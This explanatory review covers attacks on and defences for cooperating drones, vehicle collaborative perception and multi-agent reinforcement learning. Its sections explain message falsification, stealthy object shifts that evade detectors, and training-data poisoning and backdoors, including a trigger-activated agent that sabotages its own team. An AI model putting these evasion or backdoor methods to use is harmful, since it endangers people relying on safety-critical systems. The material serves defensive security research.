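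The attacks also broke the method's assumption that at most one of the four messages each member received would be false. The attacker altered every message with a fixed probability, and at a probability of 0.3, two or more of the four would be false 35% of the time. The result is a reason for caution about tasks with unshared information, but weaker evidence about how the method performs within its stated limits.

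### Weighing each message by trust

A member can avoid the overhead of consensus by estimating how far to trust each message and reducing the influence of doubtful ones. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) bases this estimate on position. Two drones flying close together should observe similar things, so their messages should be related. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary with position, learns how closely related the messages should be.

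The receiver then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each explanation, such as "everyone is honest" or "drone 3 is lying". Suppose the receiver initially assigns a 5% probability to drone 3 lying, and the messages are 40 times more likely if drone 3 is lying than if everyone is honest. The probability that drone 3 is lying rises to 68%, so the receiver gives drone 3's message a weight of 0.32.

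In the main test, six simulated drones each observed a small patch of a picture and exchanged messages to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. Random guessing would be right half the time. The filter was trained without any false messages, so it had not encountered any of the liars before.

| The one liar | What it knows | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
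| None | – | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty | Nothing, and has no aim | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Naive | The honest networks, but not that there may be a filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Cautious | That there may be a filter, but not how it works | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | Exactly how the filter works | – | 63.5% |

The filter removed almost all the harm from the naive and cautious liars, but only 15% of the error added by the omniscient liar, measured by training loss. A coastguard that tested the filter against only the first three liars would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

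The filter also needs a limit on the number of liars it allows for. With eight drones, two of them cautious liars, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for one liar and 74.8% when it allowed for two. Setting the limit too high did little harm. With one liar, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 75.1% when the filter allowed for three. The coastguard should therefore set this limit generously. It should also protect the drones' positions, since the filter relies on having the correct position for every sender. The filter considers each moment separately, so it would miss a drone that contradicts its own earlier messages.

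Yu and colleagues' method, ADMAC, gives each message a reliability between 0 and 1 by comparing it with what the receiver has observed and remembers. The receiver has good reason to doubt a message that puts the target in a place the receiver has just searched. The policy first scores every action from the receiver's own information. Each message then raises or lowers those scores, and its effect is multiplied by its reliability. Suppose a drone scores north at 1.0 and east at 0.6, and a false message would add 2.0 to east at full reliability. The drone would then fly east, but at a reliability of 0.1 east reaches only 0.8 and the drone keeps flying north.

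A second network estimates how reliable each message is. It is trained on honest messages, random messages and messages altered using gradients. Yu and colleagues label a message reliable if it favours the action the receiver would have taken without an attack, so an altered message can count as reliable and an honest one as unreliable.

Yu and colleagues then tested ADMAC against four attacks that were not used in its training. It did best overall across three tasks, ahead of the Ablated Message Ensemble, adversarial training and an undefended team. However, the new attacks were fairly similar to the old ones. Two also used gradients, with the same aim as the gradient attack in training, and the other two relied on random changes. Yu and colleagues do not describe an attack aimed specifically at the reliability network. They acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages contain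 unique information, because the receiver has nothing to compare it with.

Very simple robots may be unable to run such networks. In *Swarm attack*, Primiero, Tuci and colleagues (2018) proposed a rule by which each robot adjusts how readily it changes its current information as confirming or contradicting messages arrive, without trying to identify liars. In simulation, liars kept an unprotected swarm from agreeing on the majority opinion, and the rule was highly effective under several of the conditions tested.

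### Replacing a suspect message with a prediction

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to repair false messages. One network looks for an abnormal message and another reconstructs what it should have contained. Sun and colleagues object that such a defence has no guarantee, especially against an attacker who adapts to it. Yu and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a useful message contains something the receiver does not know, so the receiver may be unable to recover it.

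Herald, a system Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, reduces this problem by using the history of the whole team. It adds a module to each member of a trained team without changing the team's own networks. Hu and colleagues originally designed it to fill in messages lost to bad radio conditions. With 90% of messages lost, teams using it in five StarCraft battles kept 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication.

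To detect false messages, Herald predicts a probability for every possible value of each variable in a sender's next message. It then compares the surprise of the real message, measured as minus the natural logarithm of its probability, with the average surprise expected under the prediction. Suppose it gives one value a probability of 96.9% and each of the other 31 values 0.1%. If one of the 31 arrives, its surprise is 6.9, far above the expected average of about 0.2, so the message is suspicious. If Herald gave all 32 values equal probability, any value would have a surprise of 3.5, the same as the expected average, and the comparison could not help identify a false message.

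A classifier turns this evidence into a trust score, then adjusts the score using the other messages that have arrived, giving trusted messages more influence. If the final score is below 0.5, Herald replaces the message with a prediction. Lower-confidence predictions get less weight in the member's decision.

The attack tests used a battle with six allied units and 90% message loss. Without an attack, Herald won 52.5% of games. The attacker changed 10 to 30 of a message's 33 variables, replayed old messages, or used gradients to change the variables that would most affect the receiver's action. False messages were never lost, so if the attacker sent one in half of the time steps, about 83% of the messages a member received would be false, far more than any majority vote can tolerate.

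Hu and colleagues trained the verifier, the part of Herald that checks messages, with false messages in 10% to 50% of time steps. They then tested it with false messages in up to 90% of time steps and with one to six hijacked members, conditions that were not part of its training. It still restored much of the lost performance. However, they trained a separate verifier for each kind of false message and tested it only on that kind. The results show that a verifier can cope with more of the same attack, but not whether it can cope with a new one. In practice, the coastguard would not know which kind of attack to expect, so it would not know which verifier to install.

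When the attacker changed only ten of the 33 variables, the verifier could make the team win less often. Without it, the team sometimes won more often than with no attack. The other 23 variables were still true, and a team that had lost 90% of its messages could use them. Evaluations of a filter should therefore measure the team's results as well as the number of false messages it catches.

### Matching the protection to the message

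All these defences compare a message with other messages, the sender's position, the receiver's observations or the team's history. They cannot confirm a report when none of these bears on it, and a search team depends on such reports. The coastguard can deal with this by considering how much harm each kind of false report would do.

The team loses little by believing a single report of a sighting, because it can send one drone to look while the others keep searching. It still needs to limit how many detours one sender can cause, or a hijacked drone could keep its neighbours busy all night. A false "inlet searched" report can make the whole mission fail, so the team should keep requiring reports from two drones before it crosses off an inlet. Voting over subsets or a trust filter is a better fit for routine messages about position and movement, where nearby drones have overlapping information.

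The coastguard should then repeat its tests with a liar trained against the complete defended team, including any filter. Mitchell and colleagues' results with an omniscient liar show how much difference this can make. The tests should also include more liars than the defence allows for, because performance may then fall sharply, as it did when their filter allowed for one liar and there were two.

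## Protecting shared perception between vehicles

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data and can check one another's reports. If two cars have a clear view of the same stretch of road, and one reports it empty while the other reports it occupied, at least one of them is wrong. Many defences look for such contradictions. They work best when the falsification is large and an honest car can see the affected area. Newer attacks either make smaller changes or target areas that no honest car can see.

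### What a lying car can do

Cars can share raw sensor data, learned features or finished detections, which are usually boxes around objects. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, call these early, intermediate and late cooperation, though other researchers use "fusion" instead of "cooperation". Finished detections carry over any mistake the sender has made. The coastguard's drones also use late fusion when they report sightings by radio.

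A participant that sends false data can try to make other vehicles detect an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or perceive one in the wrong place. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested the first two attacks in simulated traffic, with one attacker among three to five cars and 300 scenarios for each attack.

| What the cars share | Liar invents an object | Liar hides an object |
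|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Learned features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When cars share finished detections, an attacker can add a false box. Leaving a box out achieves almost nothing, because the other cars still report the object. When cars share raw data, the attacker has to fake laser returns that a real scanner could have produced, including the shadow behind the object. When they share features, the attacker can use gradients to alter them, because every car carries the same network. Zhang and colleagues confined the change to a 5 m square, so the rest of the scene stayed almost normal. Tu and colleagues' older attack disrupted detection across the whole scene, which makes it much easier to notice.

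Shifting an object is also easy in late fusion. A receiver that gets two overlapping boxes normally keeps the more confident one, so an attacker can send a displaced box with a high confidence score. In the other two systems, the false data must outweigh the data from honest cars that shows the object in its true position.

As with the hijacked drone's messages, valid keys don't prevent any of this. Secure hardware could be used to verify the software that processes the data, but it adds cost and delay.

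### Sampling partners until they agree

ROBOSAC, a defence from 2023, picks a random group of partners and combines their data with the car's own. It then compares the resulting bounding boxes with those from the car's sensors alone. If the two sets agree well enough, the car uses the group's data. If not, it picks another group. ROBOSAC stops at the first group that passes, unlike methods that vote over every subset of messages.

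ROBOSAC assumes that the car's own data are sound, and it needs an estimate of how many partners are hostile. It can also be slow, because a car may have to test many groups of partners before finding one with no attacker. If two of four partners are hostile, only one of the six possible pairs has no attacker, so a car drawing pairs at random needs six attempts on average. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, ran ROBOSAC with five vehicles and counted an average of 7.1 checks per frame across different shares of attackers, with a maximum of 46.

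A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers the whole scene. Partners are useful because they report objects that the car cannot see, so the test has to tolerate some extra boxes. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested ROBOSAC at a fixed threshold against attacks on one to three objects. ROBOSAC flagged about 1% of both attackers and honest partners.

### Comparing maps of the road

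Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), checks particular places. Each car uses its own laser scan to draw a map that marks the road as free, occupied or unknown, and sends this map along with its usual data. Every receiver then makes two checks:

1. It compares the maps with one another. If one car marks a patch as free and another marks it as occupied, the receiver raises an alert and treats the patch as unknown, unless its own map covers it. In that case its own map prevails.
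2. It compares the shared detections with the merged map. A box on free road suggests an invented object, and an occupied patch without a box suggests a hidden one.

The second check matters because an attacker can send a false map that matches its false data. The attacker must still change what the receiver detects, and an honest car's map can conflict with the altered detections.

In simulation, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. In the targeted attacks, its true-positive rate was 80–85% for invented objects but only 38–43% for hidden ones.

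CAD works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. It can also detect a contradiction without showing which car sent false data. A majority vote can help, but not if honest cars are outnumbered. Every car must also send an extra map in every frame, and the whole perception cycle must finish within about 100 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues keep the maps small by sending outlines instead of grids.

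### Comparing features

Other defences compare the feature maps directly. LUCIA measures how far each partner's map is from the others and turns the distances into trust scores, which the fusion network uses to weight each partner's map. MADE measures how the combined features change when it leaves one partner out, and checks whether that partner's detections match the car's own.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each partner's feature map from the car's own and passes the difference to a classifier trained on honest and attacked examples. Subtraction removes much of the background that both cars observe, leaving mostly disagreement. Training also pulls honest examples into a tight cluster and pushes attacked ones away from it, in the hope that unfamiliar attacks will fall outside the cluster too.

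When attackers could change each feature value by up to 0.25, CP-Guard+ caught 97.4% of attacks and flagged about 0.1% of honest partners. With a limit of 0.1, it caught 82.1%. Another test left one kind of attack out of training. When the one-step gradient attack was left out, the detection rate for that attack at the 0.1 limit fell from 57% to 29%.

CP-Guard+ also compared the defences on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, using a detection score out of 100. The score was 79.9 without any attack.

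| Defence | One attacker, budget 0.25 | Two attackers, budget 0.5 | Median frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 1.3 | – |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 59.7 | 21 |
| MADE | 65.3 | 63.2 | 57 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | 63.6 | 70 |

CP-Guard+ is the fastest because it doesn't need to run detection again for each suspect group. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. With two attackers and the larger budget, it barely beat MADE on this score. On a stricter measure that requires a closer fit between boxes, it led ROBOSAC by 70 to 43 in the easier setting. But ROBOSAC scored 63 on that measure when Yu, Wu and colleagues ran it on the same dataset, so the lead may depend heavily on the set-up. The CP-Guard+ team also acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to their detector.

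LUCIA has trouble with several attackers who reinforce one another. *GLST* (2026) found it strong against one attacker, but with two stealthy attackers, it gave honest cars an average trust score of 0.68 and hostile cars 0.62, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

### When no vehicle is above suspicion

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard+ both treat the car's own data as correct, but an attacker might shine false laser signals into the car's scanner. Yu, Wu and colleagues therefore developed Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), which compares each frame with an earlier one, because traffic changes little in a fraction of a second. They measured the similarity of consecutive frames as the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both. This similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one.

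The method works as follows:

1. The car assumes that the first frame is clean and keeps it as a reference.
2. If the similarity of a new frame to the reference falls below 0.35, the car splits all the vehicles, including itself, into a group of the most suspect and a group of the rest.
3. It runs detection once for each group and compares the results with the reference. Every member of a group that passes gets one pass.
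4. It estimates the number of attackers from the passes so far, and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate each vehicle's probability of being honest.
5. It repeats this until the estimates settle, then excludes the suspects. Meanwhile, it uses data only from vehicles with at least one pass and updates the reference from the result.

With $n$ vehicles, $N$ tests of each and $\beta_i$ passes for vehicle $i$, the estimated number of attackers is

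$$m = \log_2\left(\frac{nN}{\sum_i \beta_i}\right).$$

If the car has tested five vehicles eight times each and they have 10 passes in total, $m = \log_2(40/10) = 2$. The estimate corrects itself. If an attacker is still in the second group, both groups fail, so the number of tests increases while the passes stay at 10. This raises $m$, which moves another vehicle into the suspect group. Once the second group contains no attackers, it passes and $m$ falls again.

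With five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker, usually within about four frames, even when four of the five were hostile. It needed only 2.5 checks per frame. In the main tests, it wrongly excluded honest vehicles only when two of the five were attackers, and then it excluded 6% of the honest ones. It recovered 79–87% of the precision lost to the attacks. Identifying attackers takes much longer in larger groups, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles (10 seconds at ten frames per second) and up to 500 frames for 20 (50 seconds).

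PRBI looks for an attacker only when the similarity falls below 0.35, so it can miss attacks that add few objects. Suppose a scene has 20 objects and an attacker invents one more. The similarity is 20/21, or 0.95, so the car does not look for an attacker. The attacker would have to invent 38 objects to push the similarity below 0.35. A single invented car directly ahead can cause hard braking, although Yu, Wu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not done serious harm. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is clean, which is risky for a car that joins a group in which the attacker is already active.

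### Putting false objects where nobody can check

CAD's maps help honest cars find contradictions, but a hostile car in the group receives them too. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called MVIG that exploits this. It represents the group as a graph in which each car is a point and each link records how closely two cars' maps agree. A network uses the last few frames to predict where, two frames later, the honest cars will be unable to contradict a false object. If cars don't share maps, the attacker estimates them from the shared features.

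CAD stopped 32.0% of the objects invented by MVIG, down from 83.5% for the earlier attack. The paper's headline figure of a 62% reduction is this relative drop, and it covers only one kind of attack on one defence. CAD stopped 78% of MVIG's attempts to hide objects, compared with 90% for the earlier attack. The attacker has less choice when hiding objects, because it can only hide ones that exist. The other three defences tested, including ROBOSAC, stopped only 12–18% of invented objects from the earlier attack, and MVIG changed this very little.

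Attackers find it harder to make false objects last over several frames, because cars move and blind spots close. When MVIG continued its attack for three more frames, CAD stopped 63% of the attempts, compared with all such attempts by the earlier attack. CAD also works better with more honest cars, stopping 15% of false objects with one and 36% with three.

Tao and colleagues suggest adding noise to the shared maps, making them coarser or varying who receives them, but they tested none of these changes. Their results hint at how much they might help. When the attacker's estimate of the maps was wrong in 30% of places, CAD stopped 52% of the invented objects instead of 32%. But added noise would also make CAD's comparisons less accurate, and the test did not measure that loss.

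These attacks still use the weights of the shared network. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (November 2026) presents a stealthy attack that needs neither the victim's weights nor any trial queries. It also proposes a defence that scores each partner on its history, which improved recovery from both kinds of attack.

### Shifting a real car by half a metre

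An object invented in a blind spot may not affect the victim's driving, because blind spots are often far from the victim. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) instead describes an attack that shifts the apparent position of a real car, close to the victim and in plain view, by at most half a metre in any frame.

The shift causes harm in the software that runs after detection. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path, and a predictor extends the path into the future. Suppose a car in the next lane appears to drift half a metre towards the victim over 0.3 seconds. That is a sideways speed of about 1.7 m/s, which becomes 3.3 m over a two-second prediction, nearly the width of a lane. The victim then brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. Shifting a car's apparent position away from the victim can hide a real danger.

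The attacker controls one vehicle in the group and has the weights of the shared detection network, but not those of the victim's tracker or predictor. The honest cars' features still put the object in its true place. To outweigh them, the attacker generates the features that a car in the false position would produce, amplifies them, and refines them with a small trained network. This takes about 36 milliseconds per frame.

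Zhang and colleagues tested the attack at three levels:

- **Single frames.** The aim was to shift an object by 0.5 to 2 m. Success meant that the detected box and the intended one shared more than half of their combined area. The attack succeeded in 75–94% of simulated cases, depending on the fusion network, and in 76% of cases from recorded real traffic.
- **Recorded sequences.** The attacker changed three frames, each by at most half a metre, and the traffic did not react. A case counted as dangerous if the predicted gap between the two cars fell below 3 m, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19–50% of the simulated sequences, but in only 7–11% of those from real traffic.
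- **Closed-loop simulation.** The victim reacted to what it detected, and its movements affected the next frame. It braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average. In another test, the attacker shifted a stopped car out of the victim's lane. The victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs, and some ended in a collision.

The 75% rate of unwarranted braking is the most striking result but also the least certain, because it comes from only 12 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 43% and 95%. Only the victim and the attacker shared data, so no honest vehicle could weaken the false signal. The victim was also driving at little more than 20 km/h. Some attacks failed because the tracker smoothed out the shift, and others because the victim already kept a wide margin.

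### Why existing checks miss it

Zhang and colleagues found that none of the defences they measured caught more than about 13% of the attacks that used these small shifts. They had set each threshold so that 5% of honest cases would raise an alarm. A detector that flagged cases at random at that rate would have caught 5% of the attacks, and LUCIA and MADE did little better.

CAD caught 5–13%. It ignores conflicts below a certain area, about 2.7 m² in one example, because maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly. An invented car covers roughly 8 m² of free road, but a 4 m car shifted half a metre sideways covers only 2 m² that it did not cover before. CAD did much better against larger shifts, catching 47–73% of the full attacks in the single-frame simulations.

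LUCIA and MADE miss the attack because they average over the entire feature map. The map has about 140,000 cells, each covering a 0.4 m square, and a car takes up about 50 of them, or less than 0.04%. Elsewhere the paper gives the altered area as about 400 cells, which is still less than 0.3% of the map.

A toy calculation shows how the signal disappears. Suppose two honest cars' maps differ by an average of 1 unit per cell because the cars look from different angles, and an attacker raises the difference to 10 units in 50 cells.

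| Area compared | Cells | Average difference, honest | Average difference, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 140,000 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Surroundings of one car | 400 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The attack adds only 0.3% to the difference over the whole map, far less than the ordinary variation between scenes, but it more than doubles the difference around the car itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered LUCIA's average trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

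### Checking one object at a time

Their defence, PoseGuard, therefore compares features around individual objects. It first picks out the objects that could affect the car's driving, then compares the shared detection of each one with the detection from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares every vehicle's features in that small area. This takes less than 5 milliseconds per frame.

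PoseGuard caught 58–84% of the half-metre attacks in simulated sequences and about half of those in recorded real traffic, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. But it mostly detects the amplification, which an attacker can leave out. The single-frame tests show what the attacker would lose by doing so. The figures below are for the one fusion network tested on both simulated and real data.

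| Data and attack | Attack succeeds | CAD detects | PoseGuard detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, full attack | 75% | 50% | 96% |
| Simulated, no amplification or refinement | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Recorded, full attack | 76% | 22% | 81% |
| Recorded, no amplification or refinement | 58% | 12% | 9% |

On the recorded data, the simpler attack kept about three-quarters of its success rate and almost escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker. Their simulated results support this, but the results on real data suggest that the trade-off may be quite favourable to the attacker. The 58–84% range is not reliable against an attacker who has read the paper.

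### Simulations, recordings and real cars

Most of these results come from simulators, where positions are exact and every car has the same scanner. Some also use recordings of real traffic, which include real sensor errors. However, the researchers add the attack after recording, so the cars cannot react to it.

| Work | Simulation | Recorded real traffic | Researchers' own test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
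| CAD | Yes | Yes, from the test cars | Three cars at a test site |
| CP-Guard+ | Yes | No | No |
| PRBI | Yes | No | No |
| MVIG | Yes | No | No |
| Half-metre shifts and PoseGuard | Yes, including closed loop | Yes | No |

For CAD, the 2023 team fitted three cars with laser scanners, radios and the Baidu Apollo driving software, and recorded eight scenarios at MCity, a mock town for testing vehicles. Their attacks ran in real time, so the timing is feasible on real equipment, and they led to collisions and hard braking. Eight planned scenarios are not enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary traffic.

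In recordings of real traffic, the half-metre attack created far fewer dangerous situations than in simulation, but CAD and PoseGuard were also worse at detecting the shifts. CAD's maps already disagreed a good deal in clean recordings, so an attack stood out less. Detection rates measured in simulation are therefore likely to be too optimistic for use on the road.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller shifts, but uncompromised cars make errors of the same size. At 54 km/h a car covers half a metre in 33 milliseconds, so a small error in the timing of two scans can shift its apparent position as far as the attack does. CAD corrects for this by estimating each object's motion, but the correction is never exact. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be troublesome in a system that checks ten frames a second, so engineers should measure how much uncompromised cars'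 measurements differ on real roads before deciding which shifts the system can realistically detect.

Attackers can also exploit a defence's sensitivity. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that makes an honest car appear dishonest. The attacker makes a real object vanish from the honest car's scan, so that the car contradicts the others and loses their trust. The attack worked against LUCIA and against MATE, which builds up trust scores over several frames. In general, the defences that resisted it best were the least sensitive to errors about single objects, and a half-metre shift can most easily evade these same defences.

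If a car disputes one object in its partner's data, it can ignore the data about that object and keep using the rest. It should exclude the partner only after repeated conflicts about different objects, ideally with different observers.

The threshold can also vary by location. A half-metre error matters for a car in the next lane but hardly matters for one parked 60 m away. PoseGuard limits its checks to objects that could affect the car's driving, and an engineer could apply the same idea to CAD by tolerating only smaller conflicts near the planned path than elsewhere.

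### Falling back on the car's own sensors

A car can always ignore the data its partners share and rely on its own sensors. In Yu, Wu and colleagues' simulations, this gave a detection score of 56, compared with 81 with honest sharing and 17 when two of the five vehicles were hostile and there was no defence. Ignoring shared data is therefore much better than trusting all of it during an attack, but it gives up most of the benefit of sharing. A defence is worth having only if it scores above 56, as the best ones here do.

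A vehicle can make this choice separately for different parts of the scene. The half-metre attack works on objects the victim can see for itself, so the victim can rely on its own measurements for a nearby car in plain view and use shared data only to fill gaps. Zhang and colleagues note that reliably deciding when a car's own view is good enough remains an unsolved problem, especially for partly hidden objects.

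A simpler rule for protecting against hidden objects follows from the results for late fusion. An attacker could hide almost nothing with late fusion, because leaving out a report did not delete other vehicles' reports. A car that fuses features can get some of the same protection by also running detection on its own data and never letting shared data remove an object that it has detected itself. This requires a second run of the detector, and it fails if an attacker has also deceived the car's own scanner.

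Neither rule helps when only one partner reports an object, such as one hidden behind a lorry or round a corner. The report may warn of a real hazard, which is what the system is for, or it may be false and located where MVIG would place it. The car can slow gently to a speed from which it could stop if the object is real. A false report then delays the car by a few seconds instead of risking a collision from behind, although an attacker who repeats it at every junction can still hold up traffic.

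## Protecting training data and shared model updates

The defences described so far all depend on training that has not been tampered with. An attacker who reaches the training data, the simulator or the model file before take-off can build a fault into the policy. The drones carry this fault on every mission, even though their keys are valid and their sensors work, and the operator may mistake its effects for an ordinary design weakness.

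### Poisoning and backdoors

A policy learns from records of what a member observed, what it did, what reward it received and what happened next. Poisoning means corrupting those records. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists several forms researchers have studied, including false rewards and false actions. In the coastguard's simulator, an attacker could use false rewards to reinforce flying past inlets without searching them. With false actions, the simulator turns a drone right when its policy chose left, so the policy learns to associate a left turn with the results of a right turn. An attacker could also falsify observations, for example by removing boats from the training images.

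Such changes usually make a policy worse overall, so an ordinary test can reveal them. A backdoor is harder to find. The policy behaves almost normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain marking on a boat, so a test has to include that trigger to reveal the backdoor.

Corrupting one member's training can harm the whole team. During joint training, the other members adapt to the corrupted member's behaviour, and the critic that guides their policies learns from its false rewards. If all members share one network, they share whatever it learned from one member's bad data. After training, a member with a backdoor can mislead its teammates through its movements, as a hijacked drone can.

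Shared datasets make poisoning easier. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which anyone can contribute recorded experience and developers train on it to save money. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Wu and colleagues' method for calculating the smallest reward changes needed to poison a team's stored dataset.

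### What control of the simulator allows

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) analyses what an attacker can achieve from between the learners and their environment, a position that a compromised simulator would provide. The attacker observes every state, action and reward, and can replace actions before they reach the environment and change rewards before they reach the learners. Each learner has its own reward between 0 and 1, so the analysis also covers teams that share one reward.

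The attacker wants the learners to adopt a target policy. Its loss is the number of decisions that depart from that policy, and its total interference is the number of replaced actions plus the total change in rewards. Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both grow more slowly than the number of training steps $T$. The attacker therefore has to make the alternatives look worse and almost never interfere when the learners follow the target, because interfering each time would keep adding to the total interference.

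An attacker that can change only actions or only rewards sometimes cannot make the drones learn the behaviour it wants. If that behaviour is the worst option in every situation, an attacker that can only replace actions has nothing worse to substitute for a good action. If the attacker can only change rewards, values outside the usual range would be easy to notice, and within that range it may be unable to cut the reward for a good move by enough to cancel the benefits that follow later. Liu and Lai prove that each kind of attack fails by itself in some cases, even if the attacker knows the environment completely.

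| What the attacker changes | What it does when a member departs from the target | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Substitutes the target actions part of the time and worse actions otherwise | In every situation, some combination of actions is worse than the target for every member |
| Rewards only | Cuts the member's reward by more than it could gain later | The target's reward exceeds the largest difference between rewards times the steps left |
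| Both | Substitutes the target action and sets the reward to 0 | The target always earns every member some reward |

The mixed attack doesn't require any knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. Because the environment always receives the target action, a member that departs from the target loses its reward now and gains nothing later. For $m$ learners, Liu and Lai prove that on average

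$$\text{loss} \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{cost} \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward that the target earns in any situation. The regret $\mathcal{R}(T)$ limits how much reward a learner misses during training compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose three drones have a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ and $R_{\min}$ is 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the bound allows 600 departures in 30,000 decisions, or 2%. After a million steps, it allows 6,000 in three million, or 0.2%. A better learning algorithm has lower regret, so this bound implies that corrupting it takes less effort.

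An attacker that doesn't know which target is best for it can first explore by controlling all the agents' actions, then launch the mixed attack. Liu and Lai prove that when the agents learn with V-learning, the loss and cost of this approach over $K$ episodes grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and learners whose regret provably grows more slowly than $T$. Neural networks that receive only partial observations generally have no such guarantee, so the figures do not apply to the coastguard's drones. The theory still suggests that an attacker may need to change very few steps late in training, so checking a small random sample could miss the tampering. Comparing the action each policy chose with the action the simulator carried out at every step would expose every replacement, provided the attacker cannot edit both logs.

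### A backdoor in one member

In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one member of a trained StarCraft team. The trigger was a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit at set positions relative to the backdoored unit, so no single observation contained the whole trigger. Once the sequence was complete, the backdoored unit sabotaged its team for 20 or 40 time steps.

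To create the backdoor, Fang and colleagues retrained one team member while keeping the others' policies fixed, and included the trigger in 2% or 5% of episodes. During the sabotage period, they rewarded that member for bringing its teammates' observations closer to those recorded when the team was doing worst, and for making the teammates' next actions differ from what they would otherwise have done. The table gives win rates for teams trained with two of the three algorithms they tested.

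| Team and algorithm | Episodes poisoned | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight members, QMIX | 5% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| Eight members, MAPPO | 5% | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| Three members, QMIX | 5% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Three members, MAPPO | 5% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| Five members, QMIX | 2% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| Five members, MAPPO | 2% | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

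The small share of poisoned episodes makes the attack look easier than it is. The attacker ran the retraining, wrote the reward and could rewind the simulator to compare the effects of two actions. A dishonest contractor could do this, but someone who could only contribute 5% of a shared dataset would have much less control.

The team was also one fighter short, because the backdoored unit left the battle. Its teammates spread their fire and some moved into bad positions, which suggests that the unit misled them too. However, Fang and colleagues did not compare it with an idle unit, so it is unclear how much misleading them mattered.

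Without the trigger, the QMIX teams' win rate was about three percentage points lower than that of clean teams. A test of 100 battles has a standard error of about 2.5 points at these win rates, so it could easily miss the difference. A buyer also may not have a clean version to compare with. Fang and colleagues also tried existing detectors. Two that look for unusual activity inside the network could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones. A third, BIRD, searches for a trigger that makes the reward collapse and identified only two of nine backdoored models. These detectors rely on the harmful action coinciding with the trigger, but here the sabotage came afterwards.

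### Suppressing a backdoor during a mission

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor a policy's action probabilities instead of searching for the trigger. They argue that a backdoor has to distort these probabilities to work reliably. In the basic version, for a single agent, the software records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability during clean runs. It then scores every time step by

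$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a drone normally gives north a probability of 0.6 and east 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is 1 if the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and 9 if they become 0.9 and 0.1. After five high scores in a row, the software replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action from clean runs.

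Yu, Yin and colleagues extended the method to teams and compared it with an older backdoor, MARNet, which uses a visual texture as its trigger. They assumed the attacker fully controlled training and could poison any share of the data. The table gives the teams' win rates for two learning algorithms.

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
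| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
| Retraining | 98.6% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

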